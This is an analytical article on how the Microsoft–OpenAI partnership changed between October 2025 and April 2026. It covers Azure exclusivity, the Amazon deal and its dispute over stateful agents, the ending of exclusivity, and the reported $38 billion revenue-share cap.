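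Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, told Patel that Microsoft had tried to multiply its training capacity by ten every 18 to 24 months. At that pace, a limit set at 100 times the size of 2025's systems would start to restrict Microsoft in three to four years, unless the contract allowed the limit to rise.

Nadella said he did not want to devote Microsoft's computing power to models that merely duplicated OpenAI's GPT series, which Microsoft could already use. The company would instead build smaller models for its own products and assemble a research team to work toward later breakthroughs. Because it could keep using OpenAI's models while doing both, its new freedom to compete with OpenAI mainly protected it in case it lost access to them after 2032.

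### The $250 billion purchase

OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services on top of its existing commitments, but neither company published a timetable. If spread evenly through 2032, the purchases would average about $35 billion a year, well above OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

Microsoft could collect on the Azure contract only if OpenAI grew fast enough to pay. On the BG2 podcast, the host asked how a company with a reported $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion on computing. The Azure contract was less than a fifth of that commitment. Altman replied that revenue was "well more" than $13 billion and rising steeply. He conceded that "we might screw it up", but said that OpenAI could not earn the revenue without the computing. Nadella said OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it.

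In return for the order, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to meet OpenAI's new computing needs. It had little capacity to spare anyway. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that week that Azure would remain short of capacity until at least the end of the financial year in June 2026, CIO Dive reported.

Nadella also gave a strategic reason. Microsoft did not want to be "a hoster for one company", with a huge part of its business tied to a single customer. He expected any AI developer that grew large enough to end up running its own data centres. Chips were also improving so quickly that Microsoft did not want to fill several years' worth of data centres with one generation of them. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst who was also interviewing him, objected that Microsoft had created a new rival by turning the business away. He forecast that Oracle's cloud, then a fifth the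 size of Microsoft's, would overtake it by the end of 2027, while earning gross margins of 35%. Nadella answered that contracts with one AI company had a "limited time horizon", and that he was planning for the next 50 years rather than the next five.

### API products and everything else

To keep API exclusivity, the companies had to distinguish the API from OpenAI's other products. They agreed that "API products" developed with another company must run on Azure and that "non-API products" may run on any cloud. They did not publicly define either term.

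Some uses are easy to classify. ChatGPT is a product that people use directly, so OpenAI can run it on Oracle's or Google's computers. A retailer whose software sends requests to an OpenAI model is using the API, so those requests go to Azure, even if the retailer's software runs on Amazon's cloud.

OpenAI can sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud, an exception to Azure's exclusivity. Rival clouds could also host OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without using its API. Microsoft therefore had a commercial reason to care how good these models were. The companies did not say whether their "capability criteria" for open-weight models set a maximum, to protect sales of the best models, or served some other purpose.

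The harder case is a product that OpenAI builds with a partner and that keeps information between steps. For example, an AI agent that handles an insurance claim over several days has to keep a record of which documents it has read and what it has done. The agent is more than an API, but it sends the model many separate requests, and each looks like an ordinary API call.

Altman and Nadella described the rule for such products differently. Altman told BG2 that OpenAI would keep "stateless APIs" on Azure through 2030 and distribute "everything else" elsewhere. He credited the word "stateless" to Nadella, and it had not appeared in the joint statement. That wording seemed to leave OpenAI free to sell an agent with memory through another cloud.

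Nadella described a stricter requirement. When Dylan Patel suggested that OpenAI and a partner might build a product that did keep such information, Nadella replied that "for even that they'll have to come to Azure". Patel then asked about a model that OpenAI and the software company Salesforce had trained together and wanted to run on Amazon's cloud. Nadella said it too would have to run on Azure, with a few exceptions such as the US government.

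The published wording does not settle which of them was right, and OpenAI's deal with Amazon a few months later led to a dispute over the question.

### Who gained more

Nolan's article makes the case for Microsoft. The analyst Zeus Kerravala told her that Microsoft had made a "major concession" by giving up its hold on OpenAI's computing, but had received "technological certainty and long-term IP access" in exchange. The largest risk in the partnership had been that a declaration of AGI could cut Microsoft's products off from OpenAI's newest models, and the agreement removed that risk. Microsoft's shares rose 2% on the day.

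OpenAI could now raise money like an ordinary company. SoftBank had made a $22.5 billion investment conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI could also buy computing from anyone, develop products with other companies and exclude its planned consumer devices from Microsoft's licence. On this view, OpenAI agreed to the $250 billion order and the longer licence in exchange for its independence.

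Microsoft did better than OpenAI on the terms they had fought over. It obtained the access to AGI that it wanted, while OpenAI did not get the lower revenue share it had told shareholders to expect and still could not sell its API through Amazon or Google. Much of what Microsoft gave up was business it could not serve or did not want. OpenAI had more to lose if the talks failed, because its funding depended on a deal by the end of the year. Once it had the money, it could try to renegotiate API exclusivity and the revenue share without a deadline.

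## November 2025 to mid-April 2026: the Amazon deal tests what was still exclusive

### New partners in November 2025

On 3 November 2025, six days after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services. Amazon would supply hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips over seven years and aimed to have all the initial capacity running by the end of 2026, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI planned to use the chips to run ChatGPT and train new models, and Microsoft's remaining exclusive rights covered neither use.

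The contract did little for Amazon's own customers. Many of them buy AI models through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several developers, but the only OpenAI models on it were open-weight ones. Businesses that wanted OpenAI's best models through an API still had to send their requests to Azure.

Microsoft also found a new partner in Anthropic, which agreed on 18 November to buy $30 billion of Azure services (Anthropic, 2025). Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic's order was less than an eighth of the $250 billion order OpenAI had just placed, but it suited Nadella's wish not to depend on a single customer.

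Microsoft would also sell Anthropic's Claude models through Foundry, its Azure service for AI models, and keep offering them in Copilot. Microsoft noted that this made Claude the only leading model on all three of the largest clouds. OpenAI could not match that while its API was exclusive to Azure.

### What Amazon and OpenAI agreed in February 2026

Amazon and OpenAI had been in contact for years. GeekWire found in Amazon's filings that they signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2023, when OpenAI could rent cloud computing only from Microsoft. Amazon later had a particular reason to want OpenAI as a customer. It had spent years trying to sell its own AI chips, called Trainium, to a sceptical market as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's. Fortune (2025) wrote that Amazon stood to gain credibility from OpenAI. Microsoft had wanted much the same in 2016, when it gave OpenAI a discount to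 promote its new Azure machines.

On 27 February 2026 the two companies announced a much larger deal, in which Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, including $15 billion on 31 March. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the SEC, sets out the terms for the other $35 billion. Amazon can invest it at any time, but must invest all of it once OpenAI reaches certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States. The commitment lapses at the end of 2028.

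The price stays at about $688 a share throughout, so Amazon can still buy at the February price if OpenAI's value rises, but may have to pay more than the shares are worth if OpenAI lists them at a lower price.

Amazon blacked out the milestones in the published documents. Two days before the announcement, The Information reported that one milestone was reaching AGI, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that the report was wrong. But Altman denied only that the deal would end at AGI, not that AGI could trigger a payment, so the report may have been right.

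The $35 billion also depends on the two companies' joint products. Under Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter that governs the investment, Amazon's obligation ends if a separate "Joint Collaboration Agreement" ends. That agreement, which neither company has published, covers the services using OpenAI's models that Amazon would offer its customers. Amazon can apparently also hold back the money while an undisclosed "Specified Event" continues. That event could be a lawsuit by Microsoft, but it could also be many other things. If Microsoft's exclusive rights blocked the joint products, OpenAI risked losing up to $35 billion as well as the sales from those products.

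Amazon's investment was part of a $110 billion funding round in which SoftBank and Nvidia also promised $30 billion each. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their money went in. At that price, Amazon's full $50 billion would buy about 6% of the company. Microsoft had committed $13 billion for its stake, which was roughly 27% before the round.

In return, OpenAI expanded its $38 billion cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years, bringing its total commitment to almost three times Amazon's investment. It also agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium chips. Data-centre companies often measure computing capacity by the electricity it draws, and two gigawatts is about the output of two large nuclear plants.

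The companies planned three kinds of product:

- A "Stateful Runtime Environment" on Bedrock, which would keep an AI agent's memory, files and permissions between steps. Amazon and OpenAI expected to launch it within a few months.
- Frontier, a platform that OpenAI had introduced earlier that month to help businesses build and manage teams of agents. The insurer State Farm was an early user. Amazon would be its "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider". On its face, that meant no other cloud company could resell Frontier, including Microsoft.
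- Customised OpenAI models that Amazon's developers could use in the company's own consumer products.

The customised models came close to infringing Microsoft's exclusive licence. As with GPT-3 in 2020, it mattered who had a copy of the model. If OpenAI kept control of the customised models and Amazon only sent them requests, they probably did not infringe it. Neither company explained who would hold the copies.

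### An insurance claim over three days

The runtime raised a harder question, which depends on how an agent works. A language model by itself is stateless. When someone asks a chatbot a second question, the model has to process the whole conversation again, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims* explained. An agent that works for several days therefore needs separate "stateful" software to keep its records and put together each request.

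Suppose an insurer uses an agent to handle a claim for damage from a burst pipe.

| Day | What happens | What the model receives | What the other software stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer sends a claim form and photos. The model finds that the policy covers the damage but that there is no repair quote. The agent emails the customer to ask for one. | Instructions, the policy, the form and the photos | The documents, the model's finding, the email and a note that a quote is due |
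| 2 | A quote for $8,000 arrives. The model recommends paying $7,500, after a $500 deductible. The agent can pay only $5,000 without approval, so it asks a manager. | Instructions, the finding from day 1, the relevant policy terms and the quote | The earlier records, the quote, the recommendation and the request for approval |
| 3 | The manager approves. The model drafts a letter to the customer and the agent makes the payment. | Instructions, a summary of the case and the approval | The letter, the receipt and a note that the case is closed, so that the agent does not pay twice |

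The model does no work on the claim between these steps, and a different copy of it could answer each day. If the other software lost its records on the second night, the model would receive a manager's approval on day 3 with no indication of what the manager had approved.

An insurer that uses the stateless API has to write the other software itself. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), this means developers must work out how to store information, connect the agent to tools such as email, handle errors and resume a long task safely. The runtime would do this work for them. It would carry forward what OpenAI called "working context", which includes the agent's history, the progress of its tasks, and its identity and permissions.

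The same claim could be divided between the companies' machines in three ways:

| Part of the work | Stateless API | Runtime that sends requests to Azure | Runtime entirely on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the records | The insurer's software, on any cloud | Amazon | Amazon |
| Putting together requests, checking permissions, sending emails | The insurer's software, on any cloud | Amazon | Amazon |
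| Running the model | Azure | Azure | Amazon |

The insurer might hardly notice which kind of runtime it was using, but the runtime determined whether Microsoft earned money from hosting the model.

The technical distinction mattered legally because the October 2025 agreement kept API products on Azure and let other products run on any cloud. Amazon could therefore host the runtime only if it was not an API product. OpenAI (2026) and Amazon called stateful environments "the next generation of how frontier models will be used". If that proved true, an exclusive right that covered only stateless requests would apply to a shrinking part of the market.

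The article *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* concluded that the runtime fell outside Microsoft's right, and said the distinction might be "clever legal engineering" but was also "a real technical shift". Both descriptions are fair. Businesses that want agents to work for days need something to keep the records, regardless of OpenAI's contracts. But the records and the model can be on different companies' machines, so the technical need alone did not require moving the model to Amazon.

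### Whether the announcements fit together

On the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the deal did not change their October terms and that their agreements had always allowed for such partnerships. According to OpenAI (2026), stateless API calls arising from the Amazon partnership would run on Azure, and OpenAI's "first party products, including Frontier" would stay there too. Yet in its own post, OpenAI wrote that the runtime "runs natively in Amazon Bedrock".

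These accounts are compatible if Amazon only keeps the records and each request to the model goes to Azure. "Natively" could then refer to the record-keeping software alone. Scott Bickley of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group described a similar arrangement for Frontier in Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026). He said Microsoft would get paid for that use if Frontier only directed requests to a model on Azure.

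The rest of the Amazon deal makes this arrangement unlikely. OpenAI said the two gigawatts of Trainium chips would support demand for the runtime and Frontier, among other work. Ordinary servers can store an insurance file or send an email without AI chips, which are for training and running models. OpenAI therefore almost certainly meant to run models for these products on Amazon's machines. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights*, citing The Information, also reported that the runtime would use no models hosted by Microsoft.

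In that case, the outcome depends on what counts as a stateless API call. Even inside the runtime, the model would receive a separate request at each step, with all the context it needed, just as it does on each day of the insurance claim. Microsoft had the right to host stateless calls arising from the Amazon partnership, and it could argue that these requests qualified.

OpenAI could answer that the insurer never makes such a call. The insurer buys a service that keeps records, and the service itself sends the requests to the model. ChatGPT also sends requests to a model internally, and Microsoft accepted that ChatGPT could run on other clouds. According to The Decoder, Amazon intended to sell only tools for building applications with the models, not direct access to them.

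Amazon seems to have known that the argument was delicate. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon told employees not to say that the runtime "enables access" to or "calls on" ChatGPT, and to use phrases such as "powered by" instead. An API gives access to a model, so the forbidden phrases would have made the runtime sound like an API.

The joint statement helped OpenAI on this point. The companies had reserved "API products" in general for Azure in October, and Nadella had interpreted that rule strictly in November. Three months later, Microsoft claimed exclusivity only for stateless APIs in the joint statement. The contract may still have given Microsoft broader rights, since the companies also wrote that its terms had not changed. But to claim those rights, Microsoft would have had to explain why it described them so narrowly on the day the Amazon deal put them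 in question.

Microsoft had a better argument about Frontier, which the joint statement placed on Azure without mentioning an exception. GeekWire took this to mean that Amazon would sell the platform and Microsoft would host it. But Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* (2026) reported that Bedrock would handle the model's work for customers who bought Frontier from Amazon, while those who bought it from OpenAI would use Azure. VentureBeat's article, as corrected on 9 March, said that Amazon would run the entire application for customers who came through AWS.

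If those reports were right, the announcements contradict each other unless "first party" meant only the version of Frontier that OpenAI sold itself. That reading is possible, but most readers of the joint statement would have taken "first party" to cover all of Frontier.

Microsoft would receive its share of OpenAI's revenue wherever the models ran. But it stood to lose the payments for hosting them and, probably more important, a reason for businesses to become Azure customers. A company that already kept its data with Amazon could now have OpenAI's agents work on that data without opening an Azure account.

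### The reported threat to sue

On 18 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon over the plan to offer Frontier through AWS. *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50B Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (Tanna, 2026) reported that Microsoft executives thought the plan was not feasible and would breach the spirit of their agreement with OpenAI, if not the letter. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times. The three companies were trying to settle the matter before Frontier's full launch. Tom's Hardware wrote that OpenAI believed its two agreements were compatible.

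The Financial Times attributed the threat of legal action to unnamed sources, but Microsoft publicly confirmed that it was concerned. In an email quoted in Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026), a spokesperson repeated that Azure was the exclusive cloud for stateless APIs and said Microsoft was confident that OpenAI understood the importance of "living up to this legal obligation". The spokesperson claimed no right over stateful products. BTW Media found no public record of a lawsuit and pointed out that the $50 billion in the headlines was Amazon's investment, not the price of a cloud contract.

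It is hard to tell who would have won. The reference to the "spirit" of the agreement suggests some at Microsoft doubted whether its wording covered the plan, and a court would start with the wording. But the October rule about API products was broader than the February statement, and the full contract may define the term in Microsoft's favour. Bickley thought OpenAI was trying to exploit "a loophole" between stateless and stateful uses. He also said several provisions lacked clear boundaries, "likely by design", and expected the companies to negotiate a solution.

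A lawsuit would have harmed Microsoft even if Microsoft won. It owned about a quarter of OpenAI and expected OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Azure services, so anything that hurt OpenAI's sales or funding would also hurt Microsoft. The two companies were also about to defend themselves together against Musk in a trial less than six weeks away.

But the threat could put pressure on OpenAI even if the dispute never reached court. Tom's Hardware, again following the Financial Times, noted that the dispute might worry investors ahead of OpenAI's planned stock-market listing, which was one of the events that would oblige Amazon to pay the remaining $35 billion. Bickley advised early users of Frontier on AWS to "proceed with caution", partly because of the dispute and partly because a business that ran important processes on the platform would find it hard to leave.

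### The April memo

On 12 April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, sent staff a memo that CNBC obtained. She called the Microsoft partnership "foundational to our success" but wrote that it had "also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which she said for many was Bedrock. She described demand since the Amazon announcement as "frankly staggering". Microsoft declined to comment, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026).

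The memo is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of how much business it had lost. Dresser wrote it to encourage her staff, and the published excerpts contain no figures for the demand. She was also describing enquiries about a product that was not yet on general sale.

Her complaint was still plausible. Quartz reported that businesses supplied 40% of OpenAI's revenue and that Dresser expected them to match its consumer business by the end of the year. Large companies often prefer to buy software through the cloud they already use, and Anthropic could sell to them on any of the three largest clouds. GeekWire described Anthropic's Claude as the popular favourite among businesses and software developers. Dresser also criticised Anthropic at length in the memo, accusing it of inflating its revenue figures and failing to secure enough computing power.

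Quartz wrote that the October 2025 agreement had addressed the limits Dresser described, but the agreement did so only in part. OpenAI still could not use Bedrock to offer its ordinary API, which businesses need to build their own software around OpenAI's models. The runtime was a way to reach some of those customers without the API, but Microsoft was disputing that too.

OpenAI therefore had strong reasons to end API exclusivity instead of arguing over which products it covered. Fifteen days after the memo, Microsoft agreed to end it, and OpenAI's models reached Bedrock the next day.

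## 27 April 2026: the agreement that ended exclusivity

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their amended agreement in a joint statement, which both companies posted with identical wording. The amendment was at least their third since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The companies published five terms but not the contract. The table compares those terms with the October 2025 rules.

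| Subject | Rule from October 2025 | Rule from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds | API products ran only on Azure, except for US national security customers; other products could run anywhere | Any cloud can carry any OpenAI product; Azure stays the "primary" cloud and gets products first, with an exception |
| Licence to models and products | Ran through 2032, and was exclusive until verified AGI or through 2030 | Runs through 2032, but is not exclusive |
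| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's technology, at an unpublished rate | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A reported 20% of revenue, until verified AGI or through 2030, with no published cap | The same percentage through 2030, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI, up to a total cap |
| Shareholding | Roughly 27% | Microsoft remains "a major shareholder"; no new figure |

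### What changed in practice

Under the October rule, Amazon could run ChatGPT for OpenAI but not the API. Under the April agreement, Amazon and Google can run the models behind the API on their own machines and sell their customers access to them. The companies no longer have to argue about whether an agent with a memory is an "API product", or whether the requests it sends are stateless.

A person familiar with the matter told Reuters (Soni, Sriram and Nellis) that OpenAI could now use Amazon's cloud without the technical modifications its earlier deal with Microsoft had required. If so, OpenAI and Amazon had been designing their joint products around Microsoft's rights, which would help explain why OpenAI thought its agreements with the two companies were compatible.

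Under the changed licence, Microsoft can still build OpenAI's models into Copilot, adapt them and sell them on Azure until the end of 2032, but it can no longer stop OpenAI from giving another company the same rights. OpenAI could, for example, give Amazon a copy of a model to customise for its consumer products, which would probably have breached the exclusive licence. Microsoft gave up less than five years of exclusivity, which was due to end by 2030 anyway.

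The end of Microsoft's payments changes what each company earns from a sale. Suppose again that a law firm buys $1,000 of access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft. At an assumed rate of 20%, OpenAI would have received $200 before April. Now it receives nothing, and Microsoft keeps the full $1,000. If the firm buys from OpenAI instead, OpenAI still owes Microsoft $200, unless its payments have already reached the cap. OpenAI therefore has more reason than before to win over customers who would otherwise buy its models through Azure.

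The agreement did not change Microsoft's shareholding. The figures of a 27% stake worth $135 billion date from October 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* repeated both figures alongside a newer valuation of $852 billion, but 27% of that is $230 billion. Microsoft's percentage had also fallen by then, because OpenAI had sold new shares to Amazon and others.

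### What Azure still gets

OpenAI called Azure its "primary" platform in 2016, when it could also use other clouds, and used the word again in 2026. The companies did not say how much of OpenAI's computing a primary partner must supply. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal* took "primary" to mean that Azure would probably run most of OpenAI's cloud computing for the next six years. That forecast is reasonable, but the published terms don't guarantee it.

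In the joint statement, the 2032 date applies only to the licence, not to Microsoft's role as primary cloud partner. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) and a Reuters summary both said that Microsoft would be the primary cloud partner through 2032.

OpenAI's $250 billion order from October 2025 is a firmer commitment than the word "primary". The companies did not mention the order in April, but nothing suggests they changed it. Two days after the agreement, on Microsoft's earnings call (Microsoft, 2026), Nadella described OpenAI as a large customer for ordinary computing as well as for AI chips.

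OpenAI must also ship its products "first on Azure". TechCrunch pointed out that the companies did not define "first". It could mean that Azure would be the only cloud offering each new product for a while, or only that Azure would be among the clouds offering it on launch day. A head start would give businesses that want the newest model a reason to choose Azure if it lasted several months, but almost none if it lasted an hour.

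The day after the announcement, OpenAI and Amazon launched three offerings in limited preview: OpenAI's models, its coding agent Codex and a service called Bedrock Managed Agents (OpenAI, 2026). The newsletter Sources reported that the preview included GPT-5.4 and that the newer GPT-5.5 was coming soon. Offering the older model first is consistent with a head start for Azure, although other explanations are possible.

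Bedrock Managed Agents is harder to reconcile with the rule because OpenAI built it with Amazon for Amazon's platform. It may count as Amazon's product rather than OpenAI's, or Microsoft may have declined to carry an equivalent. Microsoft already had a competing service, which Nadella told investors could build "durable, stateful agents".

### "Cannot and chooses not to"

OpenAI must ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary ...". The "and" is odd, but it appears in both companies' posts, so neither company introduced it when copying the text to its own site.

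Several reports replaced "and" with "or". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, wrote that the duty applied unless Microsoft was "unable or unwilling" to supply what a product needed. W.Media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms* (2026) used "unable or declines". The "and" and "or" versions give different results when Microsoft meets only one condition.

| Microsoft's position | If both conditions must hold ("and") | If one is enough ("or") |
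|---|---|---|
| Can support the product and wants to | Azure first | Azure first |
| Can support it but declines | Azure first, so OpenAI has to wait or negotiate | OpenAI can launch elsewhere |
| Cannot support it yet but wants to | Azure first, so OpenAI has to wait | OpenAI can launch elsewhere |
| Cannot support it and declines to try | OpenAI can launch elsewhere | OpenAI can launch elsewhere |

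Suppose OpenAI finishes an agent product that needs a kind of data storage Azure lacks, and Microsoft promises to add it within six months. OpenAI could launch on Amazon's cloud immediately under the "or" reading, but under the "and" reading it would have to wait for Microsoft, much as it had to wait for new data centres before 2025.

The "and" reading makes some commercial sense in that case, because it gives Microsoft time to catch up. It makes much less sense if Microsoft can host a product but refuses, because Microsoft could then keep a competitor to Copilot off every cloud. OpenAI is unlikely to have agreed to that in a deal meant to free it from Azure, and this reading would contradict the next sentence of the announcement, which lets OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud. The "or" reading is therefore more likely to match the contract, perhaps with a deadline for Microsoft to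 add what is missing. A court would look at the wording of the contract, which may be clearer than the announcement.

### The $38 billion cap

The companies did not disclose the cap on OpenAI's payments. On 11 May The Information reported that the cap was $38 billion and that the new terms would save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. *OpenAI Poised for $97 Billion in Savings Through 2030* (MT Newswires, 2026), which summarised the report, attributed the cap figure to one unnamed person. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and neither company responded to requests for comment (Palyekar, *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*). Other outlets repeated the figure, but they all took it from The Information's report.

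At 20%, OpenAI would owe $38 billion on its first $190 billion of revenue and nothing after that, if payments from before the agreement don't count.

The Information's $97 billion saving is the difference between the $38 billion cap and the $135 billion that OpenAI could have paid Microsoft, at most, through 2030 without a cap. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would need $675 billion of revenue to owe $135 billion. The saving therefore assumes that OpenAI meets its long-term revenue targets, as The Information made clear.

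Those targets are very high. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, although by the end of the year its annualized sales were more than $20 billion. To take in $675 billion over the next five years, OpenAI would have to increase its revenue by about 92% every year. The table shows yearly revenue at that steady growth rate, but OpenAI's actual yearly targets may differ.

| Year | Revenue | 20% of revenue | Total owed since January 2026, without a cap |
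|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 2027 | $48 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| 2028 | $91 billion | $18 billion | $33 billion |
| 2029 | $175 billion | $35 billion | $68 billion |
| 2030 | $336 billion | $67 billion | $135 billion |

On this path OpenAI would reach the cap early in 2029. MT Newswires gave 2028 as the likely year if OpenAI met its targets, which suggests that more of the targeted growth comes in the first years. The reported figures are roughly consistent, but they come from the same report, so they are not independent.

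Nearly half of the $135 billion would have been due in 2030, so the saving depends heavily on the last and least certain year of the forecast. The cap saves OpenAI 20% of any revenue above $190 billion through 2030. It would save $42 billion if revenue reached $400 billion, but nothing if revenue were $190 billion or less.

The deal sets a maximum for OpenAI's payments, but they will still rise and fall with its sales until they reach that cap. Business Chief was therefore wrong to describe the deal as turning an open-ended expense into a fixed one.

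The $97 billion saving also assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have paid 20% of its revenue every year. But in 2025 OpenAI had told some shareholders to expect a falling percentage, according to Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo in *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners*. Investors who believed that forecast were already counting on roughly half of the saving, though OpenAI's revenue targets may have changed between the two reports. If OpenAI earns the full $675 billion, a payment of $38 billion would be 5.6% of revenue, which is below the 8% it had hoped to reach by the end of the decade.

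Several things about the cap remain unknown, including whether it counts money OpenAI has already paid. MT Newswires wrote that it applies to "total payments", which could include that money. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue from 2023 to 2025, at 20%, would have been a little under $4 billion. If that counts, OpenAI would reach the cap after about $170 billion of further revenue instead of $190 billion.

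It is also unclear whether the cap can rise. Microsoft's earlier limit on profits was due to grow by 20% a year, and a similar increase would make the saving much smaller. In October 2025 the companies had agreed to spread OpenAI's payments over a longer period, and they did not explain how that fits with payments that now continue "through 2030". OpenAI might still be paying its 2030 bill after 2030.

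### What became of the AGI terms

OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which most commentators took to mean that the AGI clause had ended. Willison called the clause "now-deceased", qualified this with "as far as I can tell", and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. Foley also wrote that the clause was gone. Ars Technica more cautiously called the "technology progress" wording "an apparent reference" to it.

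A verified declaration of AGI would have ended two of Microsoft's exclusive rights. Those rights no longer exist, and payments between the companies no longer depend on AGI, so OpenAI has lost its main financial reasons to declare AGI early.

But the phrase about technology progress applies only to the payments. In October the companies had also tied Microsoft's rights to research IP to AGI. In April they mentioned a licence only for "models and products", and did not say whether those rights had changed or whether the expert panel still existed. They also did not mention the computing limits on any AGI that Microsoft develops with OpenAI's technology, or the safety guardrails on its use of post-AGI models.

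An amendment normally leaves the terms it does not change in force, so these probably still apply. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. If that is still true, the panel could have to decide whether Microsoft loses access to OpenAI's research methods before 2030. Losing that access would affect Microsoft's own model developers much more than its current sales.

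On the earnings call, Nadella said Microsoft would have "a frontier model, royalty free, with all the IP rights" until 2032. He was probably describing the licence for models and products, which already ran to that date, but he could have meant that the research rights now last that long too.

Removing AGI from the payment terms benefited Microsoft and may have been what it got in return for the cap. Under the old terms, its income from OpenAI's sales had no published limit, but a declaration of AGI could have ended it at any time before 2030. The new terms limit the income but remove that risk. On the growth path in the table, Microsoft would have received about $38 billion under the old terms, equal to the reported cap, if the panel had verified AGI early in 2029. The new terms would therefore be more attractive to someone who expected AGI before then, and less attractive to someone who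 expected it later. Nadella reportedly doubted in 2025 that anyone could reach AGI. If he was right and OpenAI grew as planned, the cap would cost Microsoft a lot of money.

### Whether the partnership is simpler

The companies said they had amended the agreement "to simplify our partnership and the way we work together". The amendment mostly does this, though the cloud terms are vaguer in one respect. OpenAI no longer has to classify each product before choosing where to run it, which removes the basis for the dispute over Amazon's stateful runtime. A rule about the order of launches replaces that requirement, but it has a confusing exception, and the companies have not published a definition of "first". Disagreements about this rule should be less serious, because they would concern when a product can reach another cloud rather than whether it can.

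The licence is simpler because Microsoft no longer has exclusive rights to enforce against Amazon or anyone else. The revenue share is also simpler because payments now go only from OpenAI to Microsoft. The companies no longer need to work out how much of Microsoft's income came from OpenAI's technology, which is difficult when a model is one part of a larger product such as Copilot.

OpenAI's own payments are simpler to calculate because nobody has to decide first whether AGI has arrived. The cap complicates the bookkeeping slightly, because both companies must now keep a running total and agree on what counts toward it. If the research IP terms survive unchanged, they are no simpler than before.

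### Why OpenAI signed

OpenAI wanted to sell to businesses that keep their data on Amazon's or Google's clouds, as its sales chief had told staff two weeks earlier. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that the new deal was "essential for OpenAI to be successful in the enterprise market". He expected customers of those clouds to be more likely to consider OpenAI alongside Anthropic.

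The agreement also removed the threat of a lawsuit over OpenAI's partnership with Amazon, which TechCrunch considered its most important result. OpenAI had more at stake than sales of its joint products with Amazon, because up to $35 billion of Amazon's investment depended partly on those products.

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Palyekar reported that the cap could help it make a stronger case to investors, and that some executives thought the offering could come as early as the end of 2026. With the cap, investors could expect OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft to end around 2028 if it met its targets, whereas without it OpenAI might have had to pay a fifth of its revenue every year until 2031.

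OpenAI gave up its share of Microsoft's sales. Bloomberg Law presented this as a concession in exchange for ending exclusivity, but the companies did not describe it that way. The amount OpenAI gave up cannot be calculated without the rate Microsoft paid and the sales it covered.

### Why Microsoft signed

When an analyst asked about the deal on the earnings call, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the revenue share would continue through 2030 and called its "predictability" "a real positive". She also said Microsoft would no longer pay to use OpenAI's technology. Earlier in the call, she had said that free access to partners' technology helped Microsoft's profit margins.

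Microsoft was also short of computers. Hood expected the company to spend about $190 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, and capacity still to fall short of demand at least until the end of the year. Analysts at Barclays, quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI breaks off Microsoft exclusivity* (2026), argued that Microsoft no longer had to build all of OpenAI's data centres and could use the money for Copilot and other cloud customers. This argument fits the earlier agreements better, because OpenAI had been free since January 2025 to get new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. The April agreement allowed other clouds to handle the API's traffic too, which until then had to run on Azure however busy its machines were.

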